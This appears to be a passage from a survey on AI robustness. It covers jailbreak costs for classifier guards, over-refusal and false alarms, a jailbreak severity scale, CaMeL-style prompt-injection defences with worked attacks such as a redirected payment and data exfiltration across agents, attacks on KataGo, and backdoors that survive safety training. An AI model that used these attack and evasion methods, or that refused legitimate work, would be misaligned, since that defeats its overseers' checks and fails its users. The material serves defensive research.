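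The dollar cost of breaking a guard is a useful measure of its strength, because a developer can compare it with what different attackers could afford. Even $14,000 would deter a curious teenager, though not a government. But the cost depends on the attacker's tools, so a better search method could lower it quickly. And if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

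### Why the tests disagree

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing on GPT-5.6. Both results can be true because the tests differed in several ways.

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and deliberately left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the model's response, which would have cost far more to run on every model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave describes the test as deliberately not the hardest possible. The UK institute's experts, by contrast, could adapt to each failure and had inside information about the guard. They also attacked the guard with long hacking tasks, whereas FAR.AI scored written answers in short conversations. The institute tested versions that OpenAI was still repairing, while FAR.AI tested the model after its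 release.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives some idea of how much adapting helps attackers. Cisco tested 15 commercial models against single prompts and against attacks that develop over a conversation. The success rate was higher in conversations, rising from the low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking of the models also changed. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but best of all in conversations, where attacks succeeded about 8% of the time.

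Even as a test of fixed attacks, FAR.AI's zero has a limited meaning. Suppose each attack has the same unknown probability p of being a universal jailbreak. The largest p that would still produce 1,500 failures in a row at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^1,500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.2%.

This limit assumes that all 1,500 attacks were drawn at random from one mix, but only 1,000 were, and the limit for those alone is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's software can produce more than 100 million valid combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks without contradicting the result.

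The limit also applies only to that mix of attacks. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both used the same building blocks, and the expert did not adjust any of them to a particular model. A different attacker effectively draws from a different mix, and the probability could be far higher for that mix.

A probability too low for such a test to detect may still be dangerous. If each independent try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

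1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Real tries are not independent. A guard that stops one attack will usually stop similar ones, which lowers the chance that at least one try succeeds, but an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. Developers can also cut a series of tries short. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and may restrict or ban them. Neither FAR.AI's costs nor the institute's hours include replacing banned accounts.

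There is less evidence about the models released in autumn 2026. In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure. In the tracker's prompt-injection tests, attackers compromised Google's two Gemini 4 models in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases within 15 attacks, and an open model from Nvidia in 94.3%. These percentages measure how often attackers succeed, so they can't be compared with the hours and dollars that earlier testers needed to find a universal jailbreak.

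### The cost of false alarms

A guard could stop every attack by refusing every request, but the need to answer harmless requests limits how strict it can be. The newest Anthropic guard in the table above refused one ordinary request in 2,000. Most of those refusals were probably mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million requests are dangerous and the guard catches 95 of them. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it blocks 5,000 requests, about 98% of them harmless. If catching four more dangerous requests meant refusing ten times as many requests, the guard would block another 45,000.

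Anthropic describes this choice for its 2026 models as setting a "safety margin". The guard blocks dangerous requests and also requests that merely resemble them. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, blocking many security tasks that it considered low-risk. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier OpenAI models. Both companies let a less capable model handle some of the blocked requests.

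An average refusal rate understates the burden on biologists and security engineers, who ask about pathogens and software vulnerabilities far more often than most people do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, which moved it from second place to 94th. When such complaints become common, a developer has a strong reason to narrow the classifier's safety margin. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests.

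### Why no filter can be perfect

Better classifiers can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. One reason to think no filter could eliminate both is that the text of a request may not contain the information needed to judge it. Anthropic notes that security professionals break into systems as part of their ordinary work, and that their requests differ from an attacker's only in who is asking and with what permission. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and ten of them are criminals. A filter given only the text, however large its classifier, must treat all 1,000 alike, so it either helps ten criminals or refuses 990 professionals.

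Knowing more about the user helps with this problem. OpenAI gives verified researchers some assistance that it blocks for the public, which moves part of the decision from the classifier to an identity check. The guard then depends on that check, since a criminal who passed it would receive the same access.

An attacker can also split a request into harmless-looking parts, as Rando and colleagues pointed out. A filter that examines one exchange at a time has no basis for blocking any of them. Monitoring a whole account can reveal the pattern, unless the attacker spreads the parts over several accounts or several companies' models.

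A third argument comes from cryptography. Some coded messages take a known amount of computation to decode, and under standard assumptions, anyone with less computing power can't distinguish them from other coded messages. If a language model has enough computing power to decode such messages and its filter does not, the filter can't distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones, so it has to block both or allow both. This resembles Bubeck, Lee and colleagues' result for classifiers, where an attacker erased the easy clue and left only one that no efficient learner could use. Filters are exposed to this problem because they have to use much less computation than the models they protect.

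The cryptographic argument shows that a model could exist for which an outside filter that uses little compute fails, but not that attackers can defeat such a filter on a real model. A guard could also block every message it can't decode, though this would cause more false alarms. A probe like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' system partly avoids the problem because it reads the internal activity of the model that decodes the message. But the probe is itself a learned classifier and can make mistakes.

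OpenAI accepts that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks. It aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them, which is a more modest goal than guaranteeing the model's behaviour.

### Rating the jailbreaks that remain

If developers can't prevent every jailbreak, they and governments need to agree on which ones are serious. They had no agreed method for deciding this in June 2026, when a dispute over a single jailbreak took two leading models out of service. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and limited Mythos 5, a version with the same abilities but fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

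SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's export control order banned all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to enforce the ban, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bove (2026) confirms that the administration gave the risk of jailbreaks as its reason for the order. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

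The two sides gave very different accounts of the jailbreak. Anthropic said that officials had described a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model. Anthropic replied that the technique Amazon reported had only given access to routine defensive work. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure covers only one technique and doesn't measure how dangerous it had been.

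In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later produced its own draft, with comments open until December 21, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from zero to three:

- Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A rating of three means that the model helps about as much as it would without safeguards.
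- Capability scope is the range of tasks it works on. A jailbreak that covers at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack gets a three.
- Ease of deployment is how little work it takes to use the jailbreak in an attack.
- Ease of discovery is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The first two ratings measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce an overall rating from low to critical, in which capability gain matters most. On this scale, a jailbreak that works on only one target could rate much lower than a universal one, even if both defeat the same classifier.

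Capability gain depends on what other tools exist at the time of the assessment. Anthropic's draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can find the flaw.

Other companies' models also count as existing tools. If attackers can jailbreak a rival model of similar ability for $58, a jailbreak of a better-guarded model adds less to what they can already do, so the jailbreak's rating falls even though the model's guard has not improved. The rating can help a developer decide which known jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't measure how many others remain undiscovered.

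## Guarantees placed in ordinary software around the model

Classifier guards, refusal training and detectors all depend on a learned model recognising an attack. The alternative is to assume that attackers can fool the model and to limit what a fooled model can do. Ordinary software enforces these limits, and programmers can reason about it line by line.

An agent that reads emails and can also send money is at risk because it may act on instructions in an email. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the basic design for reducing this risk, which splits the agent into two language models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, the functions that send messages, fetch files or make payments, but it never receives untrusted text. The reader processes the untrusted text and has no tools.

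*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this design. Suppose the plan is to look up Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. Text planted in the notes can make the reader return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan is still correct. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built to close this gap.

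### A redirected payment

Suppose a user tells a CaMeL agent to pay the invoice that a supplier, Acme, has emailed. From that request alone, the planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In words, it might be:

1. invoice = the attachment to Acme's latest email
2. account = the reader's answer when asked for the account number in the invoice
3. amount = the reader's answer when asked for the amount due
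4. send_money(account, amount)

An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs these steps. It labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a value calculated from other values inherits their labels. The invoice came from outside, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted, and the account number and amount inherit that mark. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule and allows or refuses the action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule for payments: neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data.

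Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the invoice. If the instructions are to forward the user's bank statements, the agent forwards nothing, because the planner wrote the program without access to the invoice and included no such step. The planted text may affect the reader's output, but the reader can only return an account number and an amount. If it returns the attacker's account number, the program reaches step 4 with the wrong recipient, and the interpreter blocks the payment because the number came from the invoice.

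The system would also refuse to pay a legitimate invoice, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is right. The system can ask the user to approve the payment. Or the user can type the amount and have the agent take the account number from a list of saved payees, so that nothing in the invoice affects the payment. A third option is to relax the rule and let invoices set amounts up to £500, but an attacker could then raise a £50 bill to £500.

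### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central property, which they call control-flow integrity. If u is the user's request, it amounts to this:

for every untrusted text d, the agent's actions follow a path through plan(u).

The rules add a second condition, that an action runs only if its rule accepts the labels on its inputs. Together, the two conditions determine which actions an attacker's data can reach.

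This has the same form as the robustness property for images, but without a perturbation budget, so the text d can be of any length and wording. Proofs about a network itself have covered only small neighbourhoods of an input, whereas this argument doesn't depend on how the reader behaves, because the interpreter treats all of the reader's output as data. This is why Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their adaptive attacks.

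The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, somebody has written suitable rules, and the interpreter tracks labels correctly. An attacker can also choose between paths that the plan already contains. For example, if the plan is to pay overdue invoices immediately and schedule the rest, an attacker can determine which happens by putting a false date on an invoice.

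A bad plan can let an attacker choose among many actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so instructions in the file could trigger any of them. With CaMeL's rules switched off, attacks exploited this twice.

CaMeL also does not guarantee that the reader model's output is true. If the user asks for a summary of a report, text planted in the report can make the model write a false one. The interpreter will correctly label the summary as untrusted, but the user may still believe it.

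### Results and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the simulated assistant used in the earlier prompt-injection tests. Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. Randori has a similar design, but its planner can approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. The planner does this before the agent has read anything from outside. Both agents ran each case up to three times:

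| Agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, rules off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, rules on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, rules on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

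With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by about 19 to 27 percentage points in either direction, but the drop when CaMeL's rules are on is still large. TypeGuard, another system with similar rules, went from completing 15 of 21 messaging tasks to completing 8 when its designers switched the rules on.

Even without labels, the fixed plan should stop the attack in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, because the attack needs an action that a sensible plan for the task would never include. The rules matter in the other 47, where the plan already contains an action the attacker can use.

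Both successful attacks on Randori came from one such pair, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The CaMeL paper reported a success of the same kind in its own tests and considered it outside its threat model. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but it also can't complete the task when the file is genuine. Better engineering won't restore this part of the lost functionality. If the user lets a document determine who gets paid, whoever controls the document can choose the recipient, and a rule about sources can only permit or forbid that.

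The fixed plan itself reduces how many tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL's planner and reader but no rules about labels. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it, so it can't adapt when the output is unexpected. Stronger models seem to cope better. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter or mark text, according to tests in *ToolFence* (2026).

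People have to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the system asks for approval too often, users may start approving everything without reading it.

### Errors in the enforcing software

When a guarantee depends on ordinary software, mistakes in that software can break it. Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL can fail to label secret information. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL labels the marker as secret only when the program changes it, so if the balance is high, the marker stays unlabelled even though its value reveals this.

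The other leak occurs because the label tracking does not cover the loop that reruns a failed plan. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

Programmers can fix such errors for good, unlike those of a neural network. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that it tracks labels correctly. If two runs of a program differ only in their secret data, the public results have the same probabilities, apart from what an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a language model writes while the agent is running. Lean, a computer proof checker, verified the theorem together with the interpreter that runs the agents.

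Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check a whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a long plan may fail at its last step after doing most of the work. The extended system, CaMeLoT, translates the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it. It can enforce rules about order, for instance that an agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from a network. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

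A guarantee for one agent also doesn't extend to a team of agents. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched data on job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator put a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the messaging agent's planner, which added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider, even though every agent followed its own plan.

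They proved that any such team has this weakness if it uses an untrusted source and its agents can pass results to one another freely. Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separately protected agents and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted them all with no defence, so the argument from the design is better evidence than the zero success rate. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the professional tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separately protected agents.

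### Official views on eliminating prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection will remain a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. It called language models "inherently confusable" and compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency explained that language models have no such separation, so prompt injection might never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

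OpenAI took a similar view that month, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gizmodo reports that the company was optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks could keep reducing the real risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do.

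These statements are consistent with CaMeL's guarantee. CaMeL leaves the model that reads the documents as easy to fool as before, and separates instructions from data at a higher level, by keeping the plan apart from the documents. Its designers also wrote that prompt injection is "not fully solved". The NCSC advised managing the risk through design, which The Record notes might mean restricting what agents are used for. A browser agent that chooses its next click based on the page in front of it is useful because untrusted text can change its plan, and a fixed plan would remove that ability.

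### When the answer itself is harmful

CaMeL works because prompt injection usually causes harm through an action, and because the attacker and the user supply different text. Software can record who supplied each piece of text and block the action.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the request that CaMeL treats as trusted is the hostile one. The harm may lie entirely in the text the model produces. If somebody gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the information comes from the model's weights and goes to the person who asked for it. No label marks it as stolen or untrusted. A rule that blocked it would have to recognise dangerous chemistry, as a classifier guard does, and would be subject to the same errors.

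The same limit applies to honesty, because a label can show which web page a claim came from but not whether the claim is true. Software limits are more useful when a harmful answer needs a machine to act on it. For example, software in a DNA synthesiser can block an order regardless of who or what wrote it, if somebody can define which orders to block.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending formal guarantees from a program's actions to their consequences in the world. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems, because testers may miss a serious failure and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. Their proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which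 effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Each part can take weaker or stronger forms. These are some of the forms that Dalrymple and colleagues list:

| Part | A weak form | An intermediate form | The strongest or nearly strongest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models checked by experts | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
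| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for limited properties | A complete statement of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proof short enough for people to check |

The AI system can remain an opaque neural network, since the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. If the specification forbids harm to people, a world model is needed to predict the effects of each output. CaMeL does not need one because its guarantee covers only which data reaches which tool.

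The proof is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is at least 99.9% if the error rate per step is one in a million, but about 37% if the rate is one in a thousand and errors are independent.

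### Whether physical and social harm can be specified

One of the proposal's examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences and proves that each one's risk of being used for harm is below some limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of human genetic material does, and predicting the effects of a new molecule could require quantum chemistry. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity also depends on the particular state of human cells.

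One reply is to prove something narrower, such as that a synthesiser can't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. This proof doesn't require a model of the human body. It is feasible and useful, but it covers only the sequences on the list, and an attacker can look for a dangerous one that isn't on it.

Social harm is harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises for that substitute. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every behaviour in the set. But if the set includes everything a person might do with an answer, almost no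 answer is provably safe, and if it is small, real people will sometimes act in ways it leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system capable of carrying out elaborate plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so adequate models must be possible by the time such systems exist. That doesn't quite follow, because a verifier has to cover every plan while an attacker needs only one that works, and the system's ability to predict may be inside a network that nobody can audit. Their stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit so that people can challenge them.

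Explicit assumptions can still be false, and attackers will look for the false ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover. Similarly, a robustness certificate does not cover an image altered by even slightly more than ε.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to put these ideas into practice. ARIA first planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this plan in November 2025 because general models were improving so fast that they seemed likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team into open-source tools for writing models,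 specifications and proofs.

The programme has also changed its aims. It had hoped to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". By May 2026, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and the programme was concentrating on making society more resilient. It is starting with cybersecurity, where what needs verifying is itself software. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

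Research on world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a plan for agents that learn models of their environment in a form a verifier can analyse. The plan builds on results in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departed from the environment it described.

Of the three parts, the verifier has gained most from recent AI progress, because a small, trusted program can check a proof regardless of how it was found. The world model and specification have no such check. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding research on how people can audit them.

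## Attempts to make other behaviours reliable

Most of the behaviour people want from AI systems has no exact definition, so nobody can prove that a system has it. Developers instead train a system to behave well, test it, and train it again on the failures they find. Researchers have tried this with a story-writing system that must never injure its characters, with programs that play Go, and with language models that hide what they are doing. Average results were often very good, but some failures always remained. People searched hard for failures in only some of these cases.

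### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, wanted to practise preventing catastrophes on a harmless substitute. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes a task in which a language model reads three sentences of a story and must write a fourth without injuring any character. A classifier scores the new sentence and rejects it if the score is too high. Every injury the classifier lets through counts as a catastrophe.

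The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements to lower it. After each round, the team added the successful attacks to the training data and trained a new classifier. Adversarial training for images generates new attacks at every training step, which is impractical when people have to write and label them.

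The team also made the filter very strict, so that it rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This blocked about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but the story writer could try again, and human judges liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
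| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training doubled the work of finding a failure, and the failures that contractors found became milder. The worst example in a sample from the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a sample from the last classifier only implied that somebody's father had died.

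The random failure rate didn't change, but it was already too low for the test to measure precisely. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the reliability to the strict threshold, which is workable for story writing because the model can always write another sentence.

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced text describing an injury. He wrote that they had fallen well short and that their first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, so it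 passed the filter.

Ziegler thought that several avoidable choices contributed to this. The team told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so most of them wrote borderline cases and the training data contained few blatant ones. The team updated the classifier only once during the third round, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious.

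Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks. If so, the doubled search time measures resistance to one tool and one group of contractors, and is weaker evidence about injuries in general. Because of these flaws, he did not regard the project as evidence that adversarial training cannot work. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check.

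One of his arguments gives some grounds for optimism. The injury classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence. But the catastrophes that worry Redwood most, such as an AI system hacking the data centre it runs in, take great skill, so a capable system could avoid them by not attempting them. A larger model would have misunderstood fewer sentences, so we can't tell from the project how much of the problem would remain in a highly competent system. Go programs are a better test of this because they are clearly competent.

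### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Researchers measure this search in visits, the number of steps KataGo takes through the tree of continuations before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

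The team trained an attacker program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It had no access to KataGo's weights and, like any player, could only place stones or pass.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computers. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

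The team then trained a new attacker against the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the original. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

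The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, but people can copy its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

These results show the difference between two measures of strength. The usual measure is how often a program π wins against ordinary opponents. Its worst-case win rate is

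min over α of P(π beats α),

where α ranges over every possible opponent. As with robust accuracy, an attack only gives an upper limit on this number. For the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the limit is about 2.7%.

Self-play improved KataGo's average results without fixing the worst case because the network trained mainly on positions from games between copies of KataGo. If neither copy attacks a ring properly, the network gets little training in judging rings, and its estimates for them can stay wrong while the rest of its play improves. Idealised versions of self-play converge on an unbeatable strategy, as Wang and colleagues note, but real training stops far short of that.

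Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. Giving KataGo more time to search helped only somewhat. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

### Three defences for Go, and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for longer, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

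Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to be one of the easier domains in which to achieve robustness, because the programs already far surpass people, the attacker has few legal moves, and playing robustly doesn't conflict with playing well.

The first defence was the KataGo developer's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the team alternately trained an attacker to beat the current program and the program to beat that attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The developer had suggested that the convolutional network judged groups of stones by a local method that failed on large groups.

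| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
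| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table, which used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the nine-round program, beat that program at 512 visits but hardly ever won at 4,096. The attacker from the final round could win even at 65,536 visits, but it needed 26% as much computation as the program.

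Known attacks were easy to stop. After each of the nine rounds, the program won most games against the attacker it had just trained on and all the earlier ones, provided it used a little search. The next attacker usually beat it again by changing the size or position of the ring or the stones inside it. A person sees these as the same trick, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. The networks seem to have learned each variation separately rather than the general idea of a ring.

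The gift attack was unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions prohibited the capture. KataGo's network receives the moves this rule forbids as part of its input, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

The vision transformer has the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore lines that both sides misjudge. They think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them, so faster ways to find new attacks would help most.

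The Go results complicate Ziegler's argument about competence. KataGo is among the most capable systems ever built for its task, yet it blunders in positions an amateur handles easily. Its average results did not show where these gaps in its competence were.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

KataGo's flaws arose by accident, but in 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted a flaw in language models to see whether safety training would remove it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the experiment. They trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to act maliciously. They then applied three standard safety methods: further training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human preferences, and adversarial training against unsafe behaviour. The hidden behaviour could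 persist through all three.

Safety training lowers the average loss on the inputs it uses. If none of those inputs contains a backdoor's trigger, the loss is the same with or without the backdoor, so training can lower the loss without removing it.

Random guessing is very unlikely to find the trigger if it is unusual. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ such sequences, so a million random guesses would have less than one chance in 100 million of including the right one.

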